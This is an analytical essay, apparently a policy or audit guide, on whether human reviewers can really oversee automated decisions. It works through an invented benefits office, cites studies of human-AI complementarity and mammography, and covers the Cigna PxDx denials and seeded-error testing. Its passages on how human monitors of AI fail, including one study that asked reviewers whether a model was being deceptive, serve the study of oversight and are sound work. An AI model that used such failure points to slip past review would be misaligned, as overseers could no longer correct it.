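| Have 21 reviewers at work | 14.4 of 18 | 0 | Pay for at least 11 more people |
| Slow the system to 288 refusals | 6.9 of 8.6 | 0 | Prompt decisions, as 312 more people wait each day |
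| Review the riskiest 200 and a random 88 | 10.7 of 18 | 312 | Individual review for most people |
| Review a random 288 | 6.9 of 18 | 312 | Individual review for most people |

Hiring is the only option in the table that gives everyone a prompt and proper review. It takes months, and it stops being enough if the volume keeps growing.

Slowing the system works immediately, but after 20 working days 6,240 people would be waiting. Clearing that backlog over the following 40 days would take 27 reviewers instead of 21. Only about nine of the 312 people who join the queue each day are entitled to the benefit, but those nine receive no money while they wait. Slowing therefore suits a short surge or work that can wait, such as code written by an AI agent, which a software team can often leave unused for a week without hurting anyone.

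Reviewing the riskiest cases and a random sample of the rest catches more errors than rushing through every case with the same staff. Suppose the riskiest 200 of 600 refusals contain 12 of the 18 errors. A random 88 of the other 400 contain about 1.3 more, and reviewers catch 80% of these 13.3 errors, or about 10.7. Rushing through all 600 catches nine, but only if reviewers work every available minute. At the 80% utilisation ceiling, they would have 4.8 minutes a case and, on the invented curve, would catch about six.

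But the office then refuses 312 people a day without anyone opening their files, and about five of those people are entitled to the benefit. These refusals may be unlawful under the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. The office could try to avoid them by giving the riskiest 200 cases ten minutes each and the other 400 four minutes each. That would catch about 10.9 errors, but it would use all of the reviewers' time. Opening the file and recording the decision take three of the four minutes, so a court might well consider the remaining minute a token gesture.

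The office could instead review the same 288 cases and hold the other 312 refusals until someone can check them. This is lawful and puts the people most likely to be entitled at the front of the queue. It is probably the best temporary measure while the office hires, but the backlog grows as fast as it would if the office slowed the system.

Reviewers catch only about one error a day in the 88 random cases, but if they spent that time on more high-risk cases, the office would learn nothing about the cases its score rates as safe. Over 20 days, the random cases should contain about 26 errors, of which reviewers would find 21. If they found 40, the office would know that the score was rating too many cases with errors as safe.

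### How well a risk score finds the errors

The simplest risk score is the AI system's own confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 AI-written sentences that people and an AI system checked for factual accuracy. The researchers ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. When people judged only the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. The reported figures imply that these 280 sentences, 15% of the total, held nearly half of the AI's errors. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

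A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found no such gain on average. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models, the combined judgments were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

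The benefits office has an easier problem than Shi and colleagues, who had to decide whose answer to believe. In their study, people correctly answered only 36.7% of the questions the AI got wrong. The office only has to decide which refusals to check, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. A mediocre score is good enough for choosing which cases to review. In the study, one model's stated confidence was lower for a wrong answer than for a right one about 73% of the time, and another's about 68%. If the scores for right and wrong refusals follow bell curves of equal width, 73% would put about 12 of the 18 errors among the riskiest 200 cases, and 68% would put ten or 11 there. The plan beats rushing through all 600 cases if those 200 contain at least ten errors.

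Two problems could still undermine this arrangement. Uncertain cases are probably harder, and if they took 12 minutes each, the reviewers would have time for only 48 randomly chosen cases. And when the system wrongly refuses a claim with high confidence, the refusal goes into the low-risk group, where a reviewer sees about one case in five. If such errors fall mostly on one group of claimants, such as people with foreign payslips, the office would be withdrawing review from those who need it most.

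### Whether automated checks help reviewers or distract them

The office could also add automated checks, such as one that compares the name on each payslip with the claimant's. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that more checks can make human review worse. Their example is a software team whose automated tests show a green light beside each change. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time turn to whatever they can read fastest, so each new light draws their attention away from the code. Eventually the whole team expects people to review the lights, and reviewers become less able to work from the code even though their hours have not changed.

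Romanchuk and Bondar have no measurements for this. They also assume that the checks give reviewers more signals but no more time per case. That is true of a "5 of 5 checks passed" badge next to a refusal, but not of a check that corrects errors or reduces the number of cases people must review.

Breast screening provides good evidence that the second kind of check can work. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women, an AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a scan. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers discovered between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 under standard reading), so the lighter workload does not seem to have left more cancers undetected. *Prospective evaluation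 of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a 33.5% fall in reading workload in Denmark, where radiologists also found more cancers. If the benefits office reduced its reviewing workload by 44%, it would need 12 reviewers instead of 21.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is a German study of 119 radiologists who could choose, scan by scan, whether to use an AI viewer that tagged more than half of all scans as normal. They still had to read the tagged scans. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others, though clear scans are presumably quicker to read anyway. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it.

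The detailed figures contain a hint of what Romanchuk and Bondar fear. Among scans that the AI considered normal, screening with the viewer found 20 cancers in 154,891 women, or 0.13 per 1,000. Screening without it found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The difference could be due to chance, because there were so few cancers, or to selection, because radiologists chose when to use the viewer. If the "normal" tag did cause the difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. But the viewer also had a second feature, which warned radiologists only after they had judged a scan to be clear that the AI considered suspicious. After radiologists accepted these warnings, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer.

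The benefits office could copy that order. A refusal that fails a check would go back for correction or to the front of the queue, and reviewers would see nothing about passed checks until they had made their own decision. The office should be equally careful about showing reviewers the AI's suggested answers. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw one model's three best answers were right on only 20.6% of the questions that model got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. This comparison was not designed to prove cause and effect. Jain and colleagues found that showing people search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, raised the accuracy of their combined system to 91.3%. That help stopped working as people became more practised, so an office would have to keep measuring its effect.

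### Narrowing the system's role or making one person answerable

An organisation can also limit what its AI system may do. This works well for agents. A company that lets an agent draft payments but not send them has fewer actions that need urgent approval. It works less well in the benefits office, where somebody still has to decide the claims the system no longer handles. Suppose the office stopped using the system for the 60 cases a day that involve self-employed income, because they contained six of the 18 errors. If staff needed 30 minutes to decide each case from scratch, they would spend 1,800 minutes a day on these cases instead of the 600 they spend reviewing them. Claimants would be better off, but the reviewers would have even less time for everything else.

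According to Romanchuk and Bondar, an organisation whose reviewers cannot keep up has only three options. It can limit the number of cases, make someone responsible for a batch or a whole system instead of single decisions, or openly let the system act by itself and accept liability for what it does.

In the benefits office, a batch owner would be responsible for each day's 600 refusals. The owner would need different information than a reviewer does, such as the error rate in a random sample, the kinds of error and who is harmed by them. The owner would also need the power to hold back the whole batch. If reviewers checked 50 random refusals a day for the owner, which takes only 500 minutes, they would find about six errors a week at the usual error rate and 12 if the rate doubled. The owner could notice a serious deterioration within a week or two.

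This arrangement puts responsibility on someone who can change the system, the staffing or the volume, but nobody looks at most claimants' files. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this when they say that batch ownership requires an organisation to tolerate aggregate risk. That is reasonable for product descriptions or code that a team can easily reverse. It is harder to justify for claims, where a wrong decision can leave someone unable to pay the rent even if 97% of the batch was correct. A batch owner who lacks the sample, or the power to stop the batch, would also be in the same position as the hurried reviewer.

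The third option is to tell claimants that no person reviewed their refusal and offer a review on request. The law may not allow this for benefits, but it would at least be honest. If half of the wrongly refused people asked for a review and reviewers got all of those cases right, the office would correct nine errors a day, as many as it does now, with far less work. But the alleged appeal rate in the UnitedHealth case suggests that far fewer than half might ask, and the people least able to write an appeal may be those who most need the money.

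### Whether requiring human review does more harm than good

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that policymakers should rely on human review at all. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), he surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Most research suggests that people follow bad advice from algorithms, and that when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Green argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance, because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm, point to the human who checks it, and blame that human when something goes wrong.

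Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the operators. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bore more responsibility than the officers who trusted it.

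Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate and fair, that the decision does not depend too much on individual discretion, and that people can oversee the system in practice. It would test human oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would publish the results, and an elected body or a public consultation would have to approve the system. Green bases this proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

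The benefits office would have failed this test before it refused anyone, because a timed trial and simple arithmetic would have shown that ten reviewers were too few. But Green's proposal might not have led to more reviewers, because Green thinks it may be right to leave a decision mainly to the algorithm when fixed rules settle it and the algorithm has proved trustworthy.

Green's first claim now looks too general, because Jain and colleagues showed that people can improve on the results of an AI system more accurate than they are if they get the right cases and information. The breast-screening trials are weaker evidence against Green, because they compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and never with the AI alone. Green also argues, independently of the first claim, that even perfect oversight would make a system with an unjust purpose, such as extending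 surveillance, look respectable. That is a serious objection to some police technology, but a weaker one to a system that compares incomes with a legal limit.

### What overseers did with a discriminatory AI

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports part of Green's case. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

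About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet this slight influence changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it.

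Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time. Frequent overrides therefore do not prove that an office's reviewers protect people from a biased system. The reviewers may be overriding it for other reasons while its bias still affects their decisions.

The experiment had small stakes and artificial tasks, and the researchers did not test the effect of giving participants more time. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends monitoring the combined results of people and AI instead of relying on individual overseers.

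### The case for keeping human review

People also defend human review for reasons other than accuracy, and Green sets out several. Some decisions require judgment about one person's circumstances, which fixed rules cannot supply. Many people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Automated decisions can also leave people unable to inspect or challenge what happened to them. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention. The article also treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness.

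These are good reasons for a person to consider a claim, but they do not justify signing a file that nobody had time to read. A claimant whose refusal gets ten seconds of attention has not received empathy or individual judgment, and may wrongly believe that they have. Defenders of human review should agree with Green here. They differ over the remedy, because someone who values human consideration for its own sake would pay for the 21 reviewers even if an algorithm alone made fewer mistakes.

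The ability to challenge a decision requires somewhat less. It could be enough for a person to review every case where the claimant requests it, provided that the office explains the refusal and makes it easy to request a review.

Another defence of having people approve every refusal is that they might stop a rare disaster. Reviewers who usually improved nothing would still be worth their pay if they noticed a faulty update refusing every claimant with children. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, cites the vigilance decrement as a reason for doubt. Htin's example is the 2021 Sriwijaya Air crash, in which the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes while the automatic throttle malfunctioned. A faulty update in the benefits office would be easier to notice because it would affect dozens of files. But reviewers could also see it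 in a random sample, so this defence justifies sampling and a working stop button more than approving all 600 refusals.

### Who should answer for the harm

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out imply that blaming a reviewer for failing at an impossible task is hard to defend. Reviewers are still responsible for what they could control, such as carelessness with a file they had time to read. They arguably also have some duty to report that they cannot keep up, if they can do so without risking their jobs.

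Overloaded reviewers may still feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose what it should do. An AI system let them choose from all six possible actions or only four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. Participants could always reject every action, but almost nobody did, presumably because this could not save the drone.

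A benefits reviewer always has two possible actions, so the result suggests that reviewers will go on feeling responsible even when they have no time to choose properly between them. The study measured how responsible people felt in a simulation, not how much responsibility anyone deserved. People with only one action did not hold the AI's developer more responsible than the other participants did. When the overseer felt less responsible, nobody else's share grew to match, so organisations have reason to assign responsibility explicitly.

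The strongest candidate is the employer, which sets the volume, the staffing and the targets. Htin analyses this with the Learned Hand formula from American negligence law. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

A precaution is worth taking if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose each additional reviewer costs the benefits office €200 a day. Eleven more would cost €2,200 a day and catch 5.4 more wrong refusals, so hiring them is worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more than about €410 of harm. Losing a month's benefit would usually do more harm than that. Under the same formula, the reviewers are not at fault, because they had no way to get more time. Courts in other countries use different tests, and special rules often protect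 public bodies from claims, so this argument is about who ought to pay, not how a court would rule.

Htin proposes that an organisation should count as negligent if it has a person oversee an AI system without designing the job around what people can do. One suggested measure is deliberate friction, such as having judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. But this takes time, and a court that required it without considering caseload could make reviews worse in an overloaded office.

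It makes more sense to hold the provider responsible if nobody could have overseen its system in a reasonable time, or if it promised in its instructions that six minutes was enough. Htin would presume the developer negligent when its system causes harm that no one can explain, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The developer can often make a system understandable for much less than it would cost all its customers to work around an opaque one. The EU's Product Liability Directive contains a related presumption, which helps victims when a product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove how it harmed them. But under Htin's proposal, a developer could fully comply with a general standard without stating how long a review takes. The presumption would help reviewers more if the developer also had to publish a tested review time.

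Lawmakers also bear some responsibility. Htin argues that a regulator who demands something people cannot reliably do is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, suggests that such rules persist because organisations can use the human overseer as a management tool for balancing compliance, efficiency and liability. On this view, the reviewer's signature is useful to the benefits office even when it does nothing for the claimant. It would be much less useful if the office were liable for every error in a review it had not given people time to do.

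## Auditing whether the job could have been done

The invented benefits office may one day have to show a court, a regulator or its own board that its reviewers could have done their job. An auditor can find out in seven steps:

1. Obtain the specification of the reviewer's job.
2. Work out the time available per case from case counts and rosters.
3. Compare it with the time a proper review takes.
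4. Check what reviewers could see.
5. Have independent reviewers redo a sample of cases under the same conditions.
6. Place known errors among the reviewers' cases and count how many they catch.
7. Interview reviewers about pressure and reprisals.

Suppose the audit takes place while ten reviewers are still approving all 600 refusals a day. The auditor should not report to the head of operations, who has an interest in what the audit finds. The EDPS checklist recommends periodic internal audits of decision logs and an independent outside audit that covers both the people and the system.

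### Checklists and tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button, whether reviewers have had adequate training, and whether anyone has told them that people tend to trust AI too much. An auditor could complete it in an afternoon. The benefits office could truthfully answer yes on all three points while missing half of its errors.

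In an empirical test, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect errors, step in when necessary and override correctly. This gives direct evidence, but it requires people experienced in such studies, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every system update or change of staff. The published version of *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* lists the timing of new tests among the main difficulties. Langer and colleagues suggest combining such tests with checklists, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer.

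To check for overload, an auditor should first divide the hours reviewers had by the number of cases they were assigned. This takes little effort and can show that the job was impossible. Even if reviewers had enough time, they may have lacked the information or authority to do the job, so the auditor should use tests for the questions the calculation leaves open.

### The standard and the hours

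The auditor needs the specification that was in force when the reviewers made their decisions. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. A specification that a manager wrote after the first complaint may only describe what reviewers were already doing. If the office never had a specification, the auditor reports that as the first finding.

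The auditor calculates the time available from attendance records, because a list of employees includes people who were ill or on a course. Suppose the office handled 12,000 refusals in a month of 20 working days. If none of its ten reviewers was absent, they had 72,000 minutes, or six minutes a case. If each was absent one day in ten, they had 64,800 minutes, or 5.4 minutes a case. The auditor should also calculate the minutes per case for each day, because the monthly average can be six even if reviewers have only four on Mondays.

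The auditor then compares this with the ten minutes that the office measured in its timed trial. Reviewing 12,000 cases properly takes 120,000 minutes, so even with full attendance the reviewers were 48,000 minutes short. If a manager objects that ten minutes is too generous, the later tests can settle the dispute because they measure how many errors reviewers catch in the time they have.

### What logs can prove

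| Log entry | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made and hours worked | The most time an average case can have had | How reviewers divided their time |
| When a reviewer opened and decided a case | That a review was too short | That the reviewer was reading |
| Documents opened | That the reviewer never looked at the payslip | That the reviewer understood it |
| Overrides | The most errors reviewers can have caught, if the error rate is known | That reviewers are careful or careless |

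Time stamps can be misleading. A reviewer who approves 50 refusals within a minute may have read the files that morning and signed them all together. The number of approvals in a day is stronger evidence, because nobody can spend more time reading than they spent at work.

Logs can also point to neglect. Suppose a reviewer had 360 minutes to review 60 files but had files open for only 120. The auditor should find out what happened in the other four hours. The reviewer neglected the work if they went home early, but if a manager had assigned them other duties, the office took the time away.

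### 1.2 seconds per denial

Auditors can learn a lot from simple counts, as a reported case from the American health insurer Cigna shows. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a process in which software looked for mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the test or treatment on the bill, and doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches. According to company documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

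At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna allotted four minutes to a different task, deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. At that pace the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, enough to occupy about 61 doctors full-time for the two months. Cigna tracked the output of somewhat more than 70 doctors on a monthly spreadsheet.

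The 1.2 seconds might measure only the signing, but the number of denials left little time for reading, however the company's software measured time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working eight hours every weekday, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna (2023) called the press coverage inaccurate and said it used the process for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer reply, it said the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and covers about 50 tests and procedures. It said the software only matches codes and involves no AI, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review the mismatches. A physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, or appeal. The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*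 adds that Cigna described the directors' review as individual, with at most 50 claims sent to a doctor at a time.

Much of this reply concerns how serious a wrong denial is. The 94% covers claims no doctor had to look at, so it does not affect the time doctors spent on the rest. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute, which is hard to reconcile with individual review in any ordinary sense.

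Whether the doctors could have done their job still depends on what the job was. If they only had to confirm that two codes did not match, the software had already done that and their signatures added nothing. If they had to judge whether a test was medically necessary for a patient, a few seconds was far too little time. ProPublica describes a man whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

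A federal judge in California has considered which of these jobs the health plans required. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the plans called for a medical director to determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the algorithm. The judge rejected a reading under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and let part of the case proceed. The judge also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the process had not handled their claims. The judge ruled on whether the complaint was plausible and did not decide what the doctors had done.

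By late August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to request permission to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

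### 86 seconds per target

Drawing conclusions from an organisation's total output is much harder. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, with help from Maven, an AI-enabled system for intelligence and command. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but this would be the time available to check each target only if one person checked them all.

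The same mistake would make the time available for each case at the benefits office look ten times shorter than it is. The office issues 600 refusals in a six-hour day, or one every 36 seconds, but it has ten reviewers, so each has six minutes per case. If 20 people had shared the work of checking targets around the clock, they could have spent about 29 minutes on each target. Two hundred people could have spent almost five hours on each. Planners may also have checked some of the targets before the war began.

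Published figures on Maven's staffing come from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq War that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. With 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds of staff time per decision, even if they all did nothing but review. This is a reason for concern about the goal, but we cannot infer from it how many people checked targets in Iran or for how long.

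Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". He may be right, but he gives no figure. An auditor would need to know how many people were on duty, how many of them had to check each target, and when they first saw it.

### Reading override rates

Managers and regulators often look at how frequently reviewers override a system. The rate is informative only together with the system's error rate:

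share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate

Suppose that, of 600 refusals a day, 3% are wrong and the benefits reviewers override 0.5%. That makes 18 errors and three overrides, so the reviewers catch at most a sixth of the errors. If one of those overrides reverses a correct refusal, they catch only a ninth.

If the auditor does not know the error rate, the same 0.5% has several possible meanings.

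| If the share of wrong refusals is | The most errors that reviewers can have caught |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | All of them |
| 1% | Half |
| 3% | A sixth |
| 10% | A twentieth |

A low override rate could come from an excellent system or from reviewers who approve almost everything. A high rate can also mislead, since reviewers who overrode 3% of refusals might have caught every error or reversed 18 correct decisions a day.

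Senior staff can estimate the error rate independently by rechecking a random sample of the system's recommendations. If they find 18 errors in 600 cases, the true rate is probably between 1.9% and 4.7%. An override rate of 0.5% would mean that reviewers caught at most about a quarter of the errors, even if the true rate were only 1.9%. The auditor should also recheck the overrides. If 14 of 20 overrides were right on a day with 18 errors, reviewers caught 14 of the 18, or 78%.

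Appeals are a poor substitute for this sample. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. An organisation that counted only successful appeals as errors would miss any errors in cases where people paid the bill instead of appealing.

### What reviewers could see

An audit that checks only how much time people had would miss failures with other causes. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports attributed it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not published its own findings. If the people who approved the strike saw only old information, another hour to review it might not have helped them. Ignoring warnings they had received would be a different problem.

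In the benefits office, the auditor should look at the screen as it was on the day of the decision, because the supplier may have improved it since. The auditor can have a second reviewer apply the reconstructability test to 20 refusals, to see whether the records explain them, and then check the logs to see whether the first reviewers opened the documents that mattered. If most of them never opened the payslip, the auditor should time how long it takes to load before concluding that they were careless.

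### Whether anyone else could have done it

The next test shows whether the reviewers could have done the job but didn't, or whether nobody could have done it. The auditor collects 600 files, including 60 known wrong refusals, and asks competent people from another office to review them at 60 files a day each, using the same screen and slow database as the original reviewers. A second group reviews the same files at 36 a day each, or ten minutes per file. The first group's review takes ten person-days, and the second's takes about 17.

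| At six minutes a case | At ten minutes a case | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders miss the standard | Outsiders meet it | Reviewers had too little time |
| Outsiders miss the standard | Outsiders miss it too | The evidence, the training or the standard itself is at fault |
| Outsiders meet the standard | Outsiders meet it | Reviewers had enough time, so something else went wrong |

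This test is easier than the real job. One file in ten is wrong instead of one in 33, and the outsiders are not tired from months of the work and know they are being tested. If they still fail, the reviewers almost certainly could not have done the job. Success is weaker evidence that the job was feasible, and it would not prove that the regular staff were lazy, because nobody will discipline an outsider for an override or hold back their pay rise for working slowly. Feasible oversight requires real authority, so a reviewer who had enough time but good reason to fear using it could not reasonably have been expected to do the job either.

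### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that someone places among reviewers' cases to see whether they catch it. Airports have long used this technique. Software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was fake.

In a non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervision agency recommends a "forced error" mode, in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs (AESIA, 2025). For example, a system that proposes how much aid a family should get would propose an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark it as wrong and enter the correct range. The provider builds the mode, and the organisation uses it for training and before putting the system into service.

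AESIA limits the mode to test environments because using it in live work could cause a real error. The EDPS is less strict, and its checklist calls for regular "anomaly injections" as long as they don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals. The checklist also calls for a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond.

The Spanish limit is safer for claimants, but people in a test environment know that they are being tested. The benefits office could meet the EDPS's conditions by inventing claimants, so that no real person depends on the outcome, and by having the software block the letter and payment for each invented case. It should test that block first. Sixty seeded errors over 20 days would be three a day, raising the share of wrong refusals only from 3% to about 3.5%. At six minutes each, they would take 18 minutes a day of the reviewers' time away from real claimants,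 a small loss that the office should count.

Chance affects the result, so the auditor needs a range as well as a percentage. If reviewers catch a share p of n seeded errors, a standard formula known as the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for their true catch rate:

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

| Caught, of 60 | Catch rate | 95% interval | Is the promised 80% met? |
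|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 38% to 62% | No |
| 41 | 68% | 56% to 79% | No |
| 48 | 80% | 68% to 88% | Undecided |
| 55 | 92% | 82% to 96% | Yes |

If reviewers catch 30 of the 60 seeded errors, the whole range of plausible catch rates lies below the 80% the office promised, so the test refutes the promise. If they catch 48, the result matches the promise exactly, but a true rate of 70% could easily have produced it too. Any result from 42 to 54 is inconclusive. With 240 seeded errors, a result of 80% would narrow the range to 74–85%.

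The formula treats the seeded errors as equally hard to catch and independent of each other. This isn't quite true, because some reviewers are better than others, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. There are also too few seeded errors to measure individual reviewers well. Each of the ten reviewers sees six in the month, and one who catches three could have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

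### How tests can mislead

Reviewers usually look harder when they know about a test, so the office should not tell them when it seeds errors. It should tell them that it does so, because secret tests would damage trust when someone found out. Invented claimants must also look ordinary, because reviewers would soon learn to recognise them if they all had new accounts and no previous correspondence.

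The seeded errors can be too easy to catch. A manager asked to invent a wrong refusal may think of an income figure with an extra zero, while the real system confuses two people with the same surname. Copying the pattern of errors that staff found in the random sample of recommendations avoids this. The auditor should then compare the catch rates for seeded and real errors. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors but only half of the real ones in the sample, the seeded ones are too easy.

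That comparison takes a large sample. The EDPS suggests examining a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including different types of outcome. In the benefits office this would be 1,200 cases a month, including about 36 wrong refusals. Checking all 1,200 at 15 minutes each would take 300 hours, a quarter of the ten reviewers' available time. An overloaded office would do better to check 600 cases once for the audit and fewer after that.

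People also change their behaviour once their pay or jobs depend on a measurement. If the office rewarded reviewers for catching seeded errors, they might warn each other about the invented names, or override every doubtful refusal just to be safe. If it set a target for overrides, reviewers would override refusals whether or not they were wrong. The office should therefore report results for the whole team and use individual results only for feedback.

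Close monitoring can harm staff. An auditor can use a log of every document and pause to check whether the job was possible, but a manager can use the same log to track toilet breaks. The office should decide before the audit who may see individual records, delete them once the audit is over, and bar managers from using them to make people work faster. Auditors can do most of the arithmetic with only the team's daily totals.

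### Asking reviewers about pressure

Rucker and Armstrong describe what such monitoring was like for Debby Day, a doctor who decided on requests for treatment at Cigna until 2022. Deciding these requests was slower work than PxDx. Each month, Cigna shared a spreadsheet that let its medical directors compare their output. Day was among the slower ones, because reading guidelines, medical studies and patients' records took time. Day also found errors in the files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had recommended denying a neck scan when the patient's injury was to the hip. In 2020 the company put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, and Day could be dismissed as a result.

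Cigna would not explain the score, so the reporters worked it out:

score = number of cases × minutes allotted to each / minutes worked

The formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors, and all but one of the others were within two percentage points. An auditor can use it to convert a target into working time per request. A 70% target gave a doctor 4 / 0.7, or about 5.7, minutes for each request allotted four minutes. That alone doesn't show the target was too high, because nobody has published how long a proper review of such a request takes. Rucker and Armstrong report that Cigna described the four minutes as the average time its doctors took, while Day and others understood it as a maximum. Either way, using an average from rushed doctors to judge whether they had enough time would be circular.

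Day said some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording for a denial, a practice people called "click and close". Cigna said it did not know the term and would not tolerate the behaviour. It also argued that rushing would not favour denials, since they take longer than approvals. Another former medical director said denials were quicker, because nurses had already drafted the reasons.

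Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee, said the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, and said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. An auditor should take such a reply seriously, since people who have left on bad terms may exaggerate. But the reporters had more than Day's account. They independently found two other former doctors, and in a 2019 email Day's manager listed case volume among the factors for pay rises and bonuses. Cigna denied that doctors' pay depended on denials or on how long they took per case.

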